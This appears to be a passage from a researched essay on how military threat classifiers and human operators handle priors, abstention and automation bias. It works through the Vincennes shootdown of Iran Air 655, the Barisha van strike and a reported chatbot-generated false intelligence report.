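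A classifier that almost never abstains is harder to notice than one that abstains too often, because it creates no queue of contacts for people to review. One warning sign is a referral rate that stays the same after the first snowfall or a move to a new theatre, when unfamiliar inputs should have become more common. The unit can check by having people label a random sample of the contacts that the classifier answered by itself.

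The referred contacts provide another check. Of those with a stated probability between 5% and 10%, between 5% and 10% should turn out to be threats. If the true share is 25%, the classifier is probably also dismissing contacts just below the threshold when it should refer them.

High accuracy can hide a collapse in coverage, the share of inputs that a classifier labels. The search-and-rescue robot had a second model, which labelled individual pixels and left a pixel blank when its confidence was too low. On simulated images it labelled 6.0% of pixels, and 54% of the labels that the researchers could score were right. On real images, accuracy rose to 98.5%, but the model labelled only 1.0% of pixels. An acceptance test that measured only accuracy would have passed the model despite its low coverage.

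## Comparing the classifier with people who expect an attack

Passing a difficult contact to an operator helps only if the operator judges it better than the classifier does. Operators also have priors, and a crew that expects an attack may fire on less evidence or misread the evidence. The best-documented case is the US cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988. The ship recorded its sensor data, so investigators could compare the measurements with the crew's reports almost second by second.

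### The shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655

The Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport used by both airliners and military aircraft, 27 minutes late and bound for Dubai with 290 people aboard. Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats nearby. The Navy's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988) lists good reasons for the crew to fear an air attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, Iranian fighters had flown during a sea battle in April, and intelligence reports warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend.

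The ship's radar detected the airliner about seven minutes before the missiles hit it. An operator entered it as "unknown, assumed enemy" and the ship queried the airliner's transponder, a radio that answers with a code. Only military aircraft use Mode II codes, while both civilian and military aircraft use Mode III. Flight 655 sent only a Mode III code, 6760. About three minutes after take-off, however, the identification supervisor saw a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and he reported a possible F-14.

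Fogarty traced this reply to how the supervisor had used his console. The supervisor had selected the airliner as it left the airport, but the area from which the console accepted replies did not move with it, so for almost 90 seconds he was still receiving replies from around Bandar Abbas. Atmospheric conditions that day let radio signals travel unusually far, so the Mode II reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

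The tactical information coordinator, who kept the crew informed about air contacts, queried the aircraft again and got only a Mode III reply, but the aircraft remained labelled as an F-14. One officer jumped up and told Captain Will Rogers that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgement. The aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings. Rogers had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles, but he waited because the ship had detected no fighter radar. At about 15 miles the coordinator began reporting that the aircraft was descending, and 20 to 30 seconds later Rogers decided to fire.

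| Evidence | Recordings and later checks | What Rogers heard or believed |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100, used by Iranian F-14s |
| Altitude | Climbing steadily, to 13,500 feet when hit | Descending |
| Speed | Rising gradually to about 385 knots | Increasing; the ship's later report gave 445 knots |
| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, 3.4 miles from its centre | Not on the centreline, where airliners usually flew |
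| Radar signals | None detected | None detected, but an F-14 can fly with its radar off |

Only the transponder and altitude entries directly contradict each other. The remaining evidence was accurate or nearly so, and fitted either kind of aircraft.

The two senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. He noted that Rogers's air-warfare adviser had passed it on without checking the console in front of him, which would have shown a climb. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that this report settled the issue. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the crew would have applied the rule for unidentified contacts and treated an aircraft that headed for the ship and ignored warnings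 as hostile. He therefore thought that reading the display correctly would probably not have saved the airliner.

### Whether Aegis had identified an airliner

The ship's Aegis combat system recorded a Mode III code, a climb and a speed that all fit an airliner, but it did not label the contact as one. Some later accounts suggest that the system identified the aircraft correctly and the crew overruled it. EBSCO's account, for example, says that the identification system reported the target as a commercial airliner, which the investigation does not support.

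The code was weak evidence by itself. Fogarty calls Mode III the least reliable mode, because all aircraft can use it, and records that Iranian military aircraft had used every mode and sometimes followed commercial routes. The radar operators could not tell how large a contact was. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, lists target classification among the functions that Aegis automated. But people still had to judge an aircraft's type, and Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify it.

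Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the system. Operators on the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, had much the same data and interpreted it more accurately. They saw the aircraft climbing, and two of them took it for a regular flight that ships' crews called the "Haj" flight. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, specialists aboard Sides had correctly identified its commercial transponder code. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* recounts that the frigate's captain, David Carlson, judged the aircraft harmless but did not tell Vincennes because he assumed the cruiser's radar gave it a better picture.

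Comparing the two ships is not a controlled experiment. Carlson based his judgement partly on the aircraft's path, which would not pass close to Sides, and his ship was not in the gun battle. Still, the comparison shows that the available data did not require the conclusion that the aircraft was an F-14.

### Scenario fulfilment and its rivals

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the crew's accounts differed from the recordings. Drawing on their advice, he suggested that the coordinator became convinced the aircraft was an F-14 and then unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack. The report calls this "scenario fulfillment".

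The report also contains simpler explanations. The coordinator may have read out the aircraft's range, which was falling, and listeners may have taken the numbers for altitude, or he may have confused the two figures on his display. The large screens that the senior officers watched did not show altitude, and *Machine Failing* adds that the smaller displays did not indicate whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. During the battle, operators had to work out the change themselves by comparing readings taken at different times.

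Some of the distortion may have arisen later, in the crew's memory. Several crew members recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet. That altitude appears in the recordings 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the wreckage was falling. A crew member who saw it then could later have remembered it as the altitude before firing.

Another explanation is that the crew confused two aircraft because the computers reused a track number. Vincennes first called the airliner 4474, then switched to 4131, the number Sides used. The computers later gave 4474 to an American jet far away. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, Rogers asked for an update on 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, compared the crew's recollections with the recordings statistically and also favoured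 this explanation, concluding that stress mattered less than the Navy had thought.

The investigation's timeline gives the mix-up explanation some support. During the last two minutes before firing, an operator selected track 4474 for five seconds, and the system showed an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. That speed is much closer to the 445 knots in the ship's later report than to the airliner's true speed. Fogarty ruled out two aircraft carrying the number 4131 at once, but someone could still have used the old number. But the coordinator recalled seeing the number change when the aircraft was still more than 30 miles away. The mix-up could therefore explain a wrong answer to one question better than it explains his repeated reports of a descent.

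These explanations can all be partly true, and the evidence is not enough to distinguish between them. The tapes contain no sound from the crew's internal circuits that would establish what each person said, and they do not show which data Rogers and his adviser had selected. In the first public account, Crowe repeated the crew's version, describing a diving aircraft outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

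### Klein's objection

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions, rejected the bias explanation in his book *Sources of Power*. Collins quotes his argument at length in *Gary Klein on confirmation bias in heuristics and biases research*. Klein read the report as describing a crew that waited until the last moment, at some risk to their own lives, because they feared making a mistake. He also found it implausible that trained people would distort unambiguous numbers.

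His main argument is a thought experiment about what critics would have said if the aircraft had been an F-14 and Rogers had held his fire and lost his ship. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region had issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 83% of them to Iranian military aircraft and only 1.3% to airliners, so critics would have accused the crew of ignoring the base rate. If critics can blame bias both when a crew acts on an expectation that proves false and when it ignores one that proves true, then bias doesn't explain why the crew made either mistake.

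Klein is right that a bad outcome does not prove a bias, but his objection is much weaker once the crew's expectations are separated from their reading of the display. A crew can expect an attack, fire on weak evidence and still report the altitude correctly. Reporting a descent while the display shows a climb is an error whether the aircraft is an F-14 or an airliner, and anyone can check the recordings for it without knowing the outcome.

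Collins doubts that the share of challenged aircraft is the right base rate, and there is reason to agree, because ships challenged aircraft that already looked suspicious. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one air-traffic control area in the region in a single week that July, and ships challenged very few airliners. The 83% therefore already reflects features such as an approach from Iran, so a crew that started from 83% and then adjusted for the approach would count the same evidence twice.

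The figure also measures the probability of an aircraft's identity, whereas Rogers needed the probability of an attack. The last confirmed Iranian air attack on shipping had been in February, so none of the 125 challenges to Iranian military aircraft in the month before 3 July is known to have been followed by one. The gun battle made an attack more likely on 3 July than on an ordinary day in June, but nobody has a figure for how much more likely.

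### A lower threshold or a false reading

Misreading one piece of evidence can distort a crew's estimate far more than an inflated prior. Suppose the crew puts the odds of an attack at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and that a descent is five times as probable for an attacker as for an airliner that has just taken off, and a climb one fifth as probable. If the crew reads a climb correctly, the odds fall to 1 to 20, or about 5%. If it misreads the climb as a descent, they rise to 5 to 4, or about 56%. Doubling the prior odds but reading the climb correctly would give only about 9%. When expectation causes the misreading, the crew also counts its expectation twice, once in the prior and again in the evidence.

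Psychologists have known since the 1940s that expectation can change what people report seeing. A researcher who reviewed the Vincennes case for Congress cited a 1949 experiment in which Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people playing cards and asked them to name each one. When shown a jack of diamonds printed in black, people still called it the jack of diamonds and noticed nothing odd. The parallel is imperfect because a number on a console isn't ambiguous in the way a briefly seen card is, although a crew member in a battle may also only glance at the number.

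The best-known experiments on how people's expectations affect their search for a target examine the opposite error, in which people miss threats because they are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. In 2007, Wolfe's group found that volunteers were less willing to report a tool when tools were rare, but that their ability to tell images with tools from those without had not changed. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff reported the same year that the effect largely disappeared in their task when people could correct an answer they had just given, so hasty responses probably caused some of the misses.

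Whether such a shift is rational depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. In the earlier example, the two bell curves are two standard deviations apart, and suppose threats make up 1% of contacts. An ideal observer who wanted the fewest errors would miss about 90% of the threats, because a more lenient criterion would add more false alarms than it prevented misses. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the ideal criterion moves back to the midpoint and the observer misses only 16%. By that standard, airport screeners who miss more bombs because bombs are rare are making a mistake, even though their eyesight has not worsened.

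Expectation can also make people shoot. Paul Taylor (2020) put 306 police officers in a firearms simulator and sent them to a report of a trespasser. The dispatcher then told some officers that the man appeared to be holding a gun, told others that he was talking on a phone, and gave the rest no update. When the man quickly pulled a phone from his pocket, the share of officers who shot him was about 62% among those told about a gun, 28% among those given no update, and 6% among those told about a phone.

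These figures cannot show whether the officers saw a gun or decided on less evidence. Signal detection theory cannot fully separate the two either, because hits and false alarms are the same whether expectation makes every contact look one standard deviation more threatening or lowers the observer's criterion by one standard deviation. Researchers can tell them apart only by asking observers what they perceived as well as what they decided. They can check an answer to "How high is it, and is it climbing?" against the recording, which is why the Vincennes shootdown is more informative than most.

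### Expectations written into rules

Military staff learn what each kind of aircraft normally does, and those expectations can end up in software. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) summarises experiments with US Navy personnel who had worked in air defence aboard Aegis ships for an average of three and a half years. Participants formed an idea of what a contact was, such as an airliner, then compared its behaviour with what they expected of that type. The six most important cues were the contact's origin, transponder mode, intelligence reports, altitude, distance from an airway and radar signals.

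Participants raised or lowered their threat rating when a cue did not fit, so they were using the evidence. But Liebhaber and Feher found no sign that anyone changed their mind about what the aircraft was. In about 36% of cases with unexpected data, participants explained the data in a way that fit their original idea. One transponder reply had a similar effect aboard Vincennes, where the crew continued to identify what looked like an F-14 with its radar off as an F-14.

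The researchers then wrote these habits into a program that rates the threat from each contact. Its ratings correlated at 0.71 with those of 17 experienced people, so they accounted for about half of the variation in those people's judgements. The program was designed to agree with experts, so it will also reproduce any mistakes they share. For example, if they all treat an aircraft slightly off the centre of an airway as suspicious, the program will too.

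Expectations can also come from procedures. In April 1994 two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The day's orders had led the pilots to expect no friendly aircraft in the area before their own patrol. The helicopters were using the wrong transponder code for that area, so the electronic check seemed to confirm this. The pilots then flew past for a closer look and mistook the helicopters for Iraqi Hinds, which they resembled because of their external fuel tanks. Six years earlier, Fogarty had called visual identification the only positive way to tell friendly or commercial aircraft from hostile ones.

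In the 2003 Iraq war, the expectation of an attack was built into the software of the Patriot air-defence system. *Machine Failing* counts three friendly-fire incidents among Patriot's 12 engagements. A battery shot down a British Tornado, killing its two crew. A Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot then destroyed the battery. Another battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The British inquiry found that Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rule for recognising these missiles covered the many types in service around the world, though it could have been limited to those Iraq might have had. Such a broad rule amounts to a high prior for a threat that was rare or absent in that war.

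The F/A-18 case had a different cause. Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce tracks that looked like ballistic missiles but matched no real object, and the operators and software reacted to these false tracks. Lowering the prior for a missile would have helped a little, but the evidence itself was wrong. *Machine Failing* treats this interaction between radars as hard to foresee, whereas Patriot's trouble identifying friendly aircraft had already appeared in training.

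Such errors still happen. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after its crew mistook the jet for an incoming missile. Both aviators survived. Days later, Russian air defences damaged an Azerbaijani airliner near Grozny during a Ukrainian drone attack, and it crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. President Vladimir Putin acknowledged in 2025 that Russian missiles had exploded near the aircraft. In both places, real attacks had justified a high prior probability that a contact was hostile. A crew under attack therefore needs better evidence that a contact is friendly, because it can no longer assume that an unidentified aircraft is harmless.

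### When an expectation corrected the sensor

In September 1983 a Soviet officer's expectation may have prevented a much worse mistake. A new satellite system reported the launch of one American nuclear missile, then of four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm. He later said that he had expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, that he had not fully trusted the new system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Investigators concluded that the system had misidentified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket exhaust.

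Petrov had a low prior for nuclear war and some knowledge of what an attack would look like, which affects the likelihood ratio. Suppose that only one real attack in 1,000 would begin with about five missiles, while one false alarm in two would show about that many. Seeing about five launches is then 500 times as probable under a false alarm. The satellite software didn't check whether the number of launches fitted a real attack. It checked whether each bright spot looked like a rocket, and sunlight at an unfamiliar angle produced spots that did.

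Petrov's expectation helped because he could check it against a second sensor and had time to wait. His case does not show that people's expectations are generally safer than software. An attacker who knew that he expected a large first strike could have begun with five missiles. Aboard Vincennes, the crew's beliefs about how airliners and attackers behave made them more suspicious of an aircraft that was only a few miles off the centre of its airway.

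### How people and classifiers differ

A classifier's prior comes mainly from the mix of classes in its training data, while an operator's comes from briefings, recent events and fear. An operator's prior can therefore change within minutes, for example when gunboats open fire, while a fixed classifier's stays the same. But a crew may keep a wartime prior after the danger has passed, or apply it to every aircraft. Standing procedures also add a prior, as when Flight 655 was labelled "unknown, assumed enemy" before anyone had reported a military transponder code.

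Classifiers and people differ more sharply in how a prior affects the evidence. When an engineer corrects a classifier's output for a new base rate, the features that the network extracts from the image do not change, so the correction cannot turn a measured climb into a descent. However, expectations that a network learned from context can override what it detects. In the earlier counting experiments, vision-language models gave answers that did not reflect details present in their internal features. Something similar may have happened aboard Vincennes, where the consoles showed a climb while the coordinator reported a descent.

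People have one clear advantage with unfamiliar objects because they can answer "I don't know what that is" without the detector or extra class that a classifier needs. But they do not always give that answer. The F-15 pilots had a choice between a Hind and a Black Hawk with unusual tanks, and they chose the type they expected.

Direct comparisons of people and networks on altered photographs have had mixed results. In 2021 Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested 90 people and a range of networks on 17 sets of images with alterations such as noise, blur and changed textures. The best networks, which had been trained on enormous collections of images, matched or beat people on most of the sets. But the people saw each image for only a fifth of a second, so the result is weak evidence about an operator who can study a picture. In the 2026 counting experiment by Alzahrani and colleagues, people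 did far better than the models on altered pictures. Networks have largely caught up with people on general degradation such as noise, but recent models still do badly when a familiar object has one unfamiliar detail. Snow on a radar image may be closer to general degradation, and a truck with a launcher hidden on its back may be closer to a familiar object with an unfamiliar detail.

The 2026 experiment also comes closest to changing expectations in both people and machines. Both were warned that some pictures had been altered, although the people already had almost no room to improve. The experiment did not vary how often altered pictures appeared or use military images. A better test would show the same radar images to air-defence crews and a classifier, vary the true share of threats and what the crews were told about it, and record each altitude or outline they reported as well as their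 final label.

People are also less likely than copies of one network to make the same errors. If two operators each miss 10% of threats and their errors are independent, they will both miss the same threat only 1% of the time. If a network also misses 10% of threats, two copies given the same readings will miss the same 10%, and so will all 50 copies in a fleet of 50 ships. A 2020 study by Geirhos's group found that even networks of different designs tend to fail on the same images, and that they agree in their errors more than people do.

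Officers on Sides and Vincennes reached different conclusions about the same airliner, whereas identical classifiers would have agreed. The disagreement saved nobody, because Carlson kept his conclusion to himself. People in a single control room can also repeat one another's judgements instead of forming their own. Crowe noted that three other members of the crew supported the coordinator's report of a descent, but that they may not have reached that view independently. If they did not, the four reports were worth about as much as one. Rogers's adviser said he had no reason to doubt colleagues he knew to be reliable.

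An engineer can find a classifier's class mix in its training records, use a formula to replace it, and rerun the old inputs to see what would have changed. Expectations that the network has learned from backgrounds are harder to find and remove. Investigators cannot rerun a crew's decisions with different expectations. Fogarty could reconstruct when the aircraft was at each altitude to within seconds, but his only evidence of the coordinator's state of mind was testimony and the opinion of two medical officers.

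Telling people to change their expectations is not a reliable remedy either. In the 2007 luggage experiments, several attempts to make volunteers adopt a better criterion failed. They did adopt one after a short burst of practice in which targets were common and they learned at once whether each answer was right, and they kept it for a while after targets became rare again. For a crew that has spent a month expecting F-14s, the equivalent would be regular drills full of airliners. Fogarty recommended something similar, with test targets that fly like commercial aircraft, with the proper codes, near simulated attackers.

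## Designing how operators use the classifier's output

A classifier's output can already reflect the crew's expectations. If intelligence suggests that one contact in five is hostile, an engineer can set the classifier's prior to match, which affects every probability on the screen. An operator who has read the same intelligence may then adjust the probability for it again, counting it twice.

### Counting a prior twice

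Suppose a reading is 10 times as probable for a threat as for a non-threat, and the prior odds of a threat are 1 to 4. Bayes' rule gives posterior odds of 10 to 4, or a probability of 71%. An operator who treats the 71% as new evidence and applies the prior again gets odds of 10 to 16, or 38%, and wrongly concludes that the contact is probably harmless.

With prior odds of 4 to 1, the correct posterior odds are 40 to 1, a probability of 98%. Counting the prior twice gives 160 to 1, or 99.4%. This cuts the stated chance of being wrong from one in 41 to one in 161, even though the two percentages look almost the same. If a commander allows engagement only above 99%, the double count permits engagement of a contact that needs another look.

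Operators can make this mistake without doing any arithmetic. If a classifier's 71% threat estimate already allows for how quiet the area is, an operator who thinks "nothing ever happens here, so it's probably harmless" is counting the quietness twice.

Operators can just as easily leave the prior out. A network trained on an even mix and never corrected shows 91% for the same reading, and the operator should apply the prior odds of 1 to 4, which lowers it to 71%. Whether an operator should adjust a probability therefore depends on how the engineers set the prior, which the operator can't tell from the probability alone.

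### Showing the evidence and the prior separately

A display can prevent both mistakes by showing the parts of the calculation as well as the result. For the contact above, it might look like this:

| Item | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Evidence | This track is 10 times as probable for a missile as for an airliner |
| Prior | 1 missile to 4 airliners, set at 06:00 from intelligence and last week's traffic |
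| Combined | 71% missile |
| Inputs used | Speed, height, course, distance from the airway |
| Familiarity | Similar to the training data |

An operator with newer information can change the prior and have the software recalculate the combined figure. If a raid has begun and the crew now thinks missiles and airliners are equally likely, the combined figure rises to 91%.

Operators should still add evidence that the classifier lacks, and the list of inputs helps them identify it. Suppose an airliner is due on this route at this minute, and such a match with the timetable is five times as probable for an airliner as for a missile. The odds that the contact is a missile fall from 10:4 to 2:4, a probability of 33%. No evidence is counted twice, because the classifier did not use the timetable. An operator who instead lowered the odds because the contact was close to the airway would be counting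 evidence the classifier had already used.

A developer can recover the likelihood ratio by dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds they are based on, which here gives 2.5 / 0.25 = 10. The result is only as accurate as the classifier's calibration. With more than two classes, the display also has to show which two the ratio compares, because a ratio for "threat" in general changes with the mix of threats.

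If the OOD detector flags the contact, the display should remove the ratio and the combined probability but keep the measurements, such as the contact's height and whether it is rising or falling.

Five lines per contact may be too much for a crew with ten seconds to decide. The display could show only the combined figure, marked "base rate included", with the other lines one click away. The arithmetic is a reason to separate the two parts, but it doesn't show whether tired people will use them properly. A unit could run a simple test by telling operators that one contact in five is hostile, showing them a 71% that already includes this, and asking for their own estimate. Answers clustering near 38% would suggest that operators had counted the base rate twice.

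### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. The opposite fault, rejecting a machine's good advice, is called algorithm aversion.

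Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn measured errors of commission in an aircraft-identification experiment run in 2022 and published in 2024. Their sample was 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. In May 2025, they and Laura Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample aged 25 or under who had attended university.

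Participants had to use the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In the five easier rounds the visible features were enough for a correct answer.

After giving a first answer, most participants received advice and were told it came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The text described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still undergoing testing. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right, and participants could then keep or change their answer. Participants in a control condition received no advice and could not change their answer.

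| | Cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easy trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of those trials | 3.9% (20) | 9.0% (143) |
| Rejected right advice, as a share of those trials | 44.4% (229) | 45.1% (718) |
| Predicted rate of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the easy trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The last row comes from a regression on the 870 trials with wrong advice, adjusted for age, sex, practice score, attitudes to AI and experience of it. An officer who wants to know how often people will follow a classifier when it is wrong should use the 8.3% and 18.2%.

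Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in AI was better calibrated, and suggest that military education may be the reason. The difference between the groups is large, but it has other possible explanations. With two possible answers, a practice score of 52% is barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The regression adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds give only a very rough measure of a person's skill. The civilians also came from many countries and took part before chatbots became common, and 43% of them were men, compared with 72% of the cadets.

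The cadets were also more reluctant to change any answer. That helped them here because the advice was right only about half the time, so it contained no information. With a classifier that is right 95% of the time, the same reluctance would cause many errors.

The figures for rejecting correct advice probably include many cases in which people had already given the right answer, because the paper counts advice as followed only when the person changes an answer. About 258 of the cadets' 516 trials should have had correct advice. Rejecting it 229 times would mean rejecting it almost nine times in ten, which is hard to believe of people who did well in practice. Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer. But the design would produce only about 524 easy trials with AI advice in total, so such a filter could have removed very few. They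 do acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the machine.

Neither experiment varied the base rate or told participants how common enemy aircraft were, so they can't show whether people count a prior twice. Every aircraft belonged to one of two known groups, so the experiments also didn't test how people respond to an unfamiliar one. The design couldn't measure errors of omission, which may matter more for a crew watching a screen on which the classifier has marked nothing.

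Participants also gave their own answer before they saw the advice. An operator looking at a Maven screen immediately sees a yellow box around the object and may never form a separate opinion, so automation bias could well be worse than in the experiment. Where there is time, a system can ask for the operator's judgement before revealing the label, as the experiment did. This also produces a record of how often the operator is right without help, which a unit needs when deciding which contacts to refer to whom.

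Making the classifier more accurate can make its remaining errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Trust can also carry over from one system to another. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* describes a study in which drivers who first used a more capable automated system then placed more trust in other systems that might be less capable. A crew that moves from a well-tested classifier to a new one could do the same.

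Procedures matter too. The same work describes the US Army's management of Patriot as biased towards the system and the Navy's management of Aegis as biased towards the human, but neither approach prevented disasters.

### Telling operators how far to trust a label

The descriptions of the adviser in the aircraft experiment communicated uncertainty crudely, but the cadets responded to them. They changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still undergoing tests. Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made almost no difference. Comparable civilians changed their answer at nearly the same rate under both descriptions (11.7% and 11.4%), although in the full sample of 9,000, an adviser described as well tested persuaded people significantly more often.

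Advice from the "well-tested" source was no more likely to be right, so participants gained nothing by heeding the description. Heeding it would be sensible in a real system, where testing provides some evidence of accuracy, but the civilians' results suggest that some people will ignore it. Operators also can't use a description of the whole system to decide which individual labels to doubt, which is the purpose of a confidence score or an "unfamiliar" flag.

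*Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment* (Schulze, Gallant and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned test of a warning that changes from case to case. The software, Cognitive Shadow, learns from an expert's past decisions and offers advice on new ones. A second model learns when the first tends to be wrong and uses this to estimate how reliable the advice is in each case, which the researchers call metacognition.

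The researchers have so far published only a baseline study, in which participants had no AI help. Thirty-five people, mostly students, watched several 12-minute scenarios, each with 30 simulated contacts. For each contact, they counted how many of seven features were suspicious and labelled it "friendly" if two or fewer were, "uncertain" for three or four, and "suspect" for five or more. The features changed twice during a scenario, so people had to keep checking.

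Participants chose the correct label 81% of the time on average. They correctly labelled 96% to 98% of friendly contacts but only 60% to 75% of suspect ones. When they answered "suspect", they were right at least 90% of the time. Most of their mistakes were labels one step too low, for example "uncertain" when the correct label was "suspect". Schulze and colleagues call this a conservative strategy that keeps people from overstating threats. It would be risky on a warship, where a missed threat may be the worse error.

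The baseline matters for the aid because the researchers also collected these decisions to train Cognitive Shadow. A model that learns to imitate people who miss a quarter or more of suspect contacts will tend to miss them too, and its agreement with the operator will look like confirmation. The second model could reduce the problem if someone supplies the right answers to train it on. But its reliability estimates are likely to be poor in situations unlike its training data, so it would not replace an OOD detector.

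In this task, the "uncertain" label means that a contact has a moderate number of suspicious features. It does not mean that the person is unsure or that the contact is of an unknown kind, so the baseline can't be used to predict how people will react to an "unfamiliar" flag.

People may ignore a flag. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recount that the driver in the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made the alerts more prominent, and four months later the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation that covered the update. A flag that removes the classifier's probability from the screen is harder to overlook than one that adds a warning beside it.

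### The van at Barisha

On 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound near the Syrian village of Barisha where Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, was hiding. During the raid, US helicopters fired on a van a few hundred metres away. Two men died and a third, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, lost his right hand. Barakat says they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press.

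*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), published by The Intercept in November, describes the software's part in the strike. Shabibi writes that most US surveillance was pointed at the compound, and that Project Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander then called in the attack. According to Shabibi's *Maven's dawn*, a version of the article on the website of the monitoring group Airwars, Maven's role had become public only that year, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

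The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It said that the men were enemy combatants who had ignored warning shots, and that its forces had used appropriate and proportionate force. In 2024 US Central Command told NPR that a second review was nearly finished and would finally determine whether the men were civilians. Shabibi writes that the results were never released.

According to a confidential 2020 Pentagon report described in NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023), troops saw the van approach a junction where US forces had fought combatants moments earlier, then turn towards the compound. An aircraft fired warning shots across the road 15 to 20 metres ahead of the van. Even at 15 miles per hour, the driver would have had only two or three seconds to react. NPR found that the Pentagon's only evidence that the men were combatants was the troops'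 split-second assessment.

Maven does not label the van hostile in any of these accounts. Its detection was evidence that a vehicle was there, and people judged the vehicle to be a threat. They had strong reasons to expect one, because a raid was in progress and there was fighting nearby. People probably missed the van because they were watching the compound, but an object can seem to have been hiding when software finds it after people have missed it.

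The troops took the van's failure to stop as evidence of hostility. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely a civilian driver would have been to drive on too. Suppose 95% of attackers would drive on after warning shots, and 90% of civilians would do the same if they had only two seconds to react. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, so the failure to stop raises a 20% probability of an attack only to 21%. If civilians had enough time to react that only 5% drove on, the ratio would be 19 and the probability would rise to 83%. These percentages are invented, but a two-second warning would be a poor test under any plausible ones. A display could show the time since the warning beside the contact, to help operators avoid mistaking a driver's surprise for hostile intent.

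Early versions of Maven were also often wrong about what they had found. According to Lawfare's account of Manson's book, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes during a live raid when no human screener had, but more than half of the detections were incorrect. An operator who remembers that success better than the false detections will trust later detections too much.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

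Operators can also fail to realise that what they are reading came from a machine. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) describes such a case from that spring, during the US war with Iran. A report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

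Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarises an account from CNN's sources. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air by the time officials examined the report more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced it.

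The account depends on unnamed sources, one of whom called the report "entirely false". CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

A chatbot's interpretation of a manifest can affect a threat classifier's output through the prior, which intelligence reports help to set. If software reads a sensor track, an analyst turns its conclusion into a report, and the report raises the prior for the same contact, then the calculation counts the same evidence twice. With prior odds of 1 to 4 and a likelihood ratio of 10, this gives odds of 100 to 4, or a probability of 96% instead of 71%. The operator sees a sensor and an intelligence report that agree, and cannot tell that both came from the same track.

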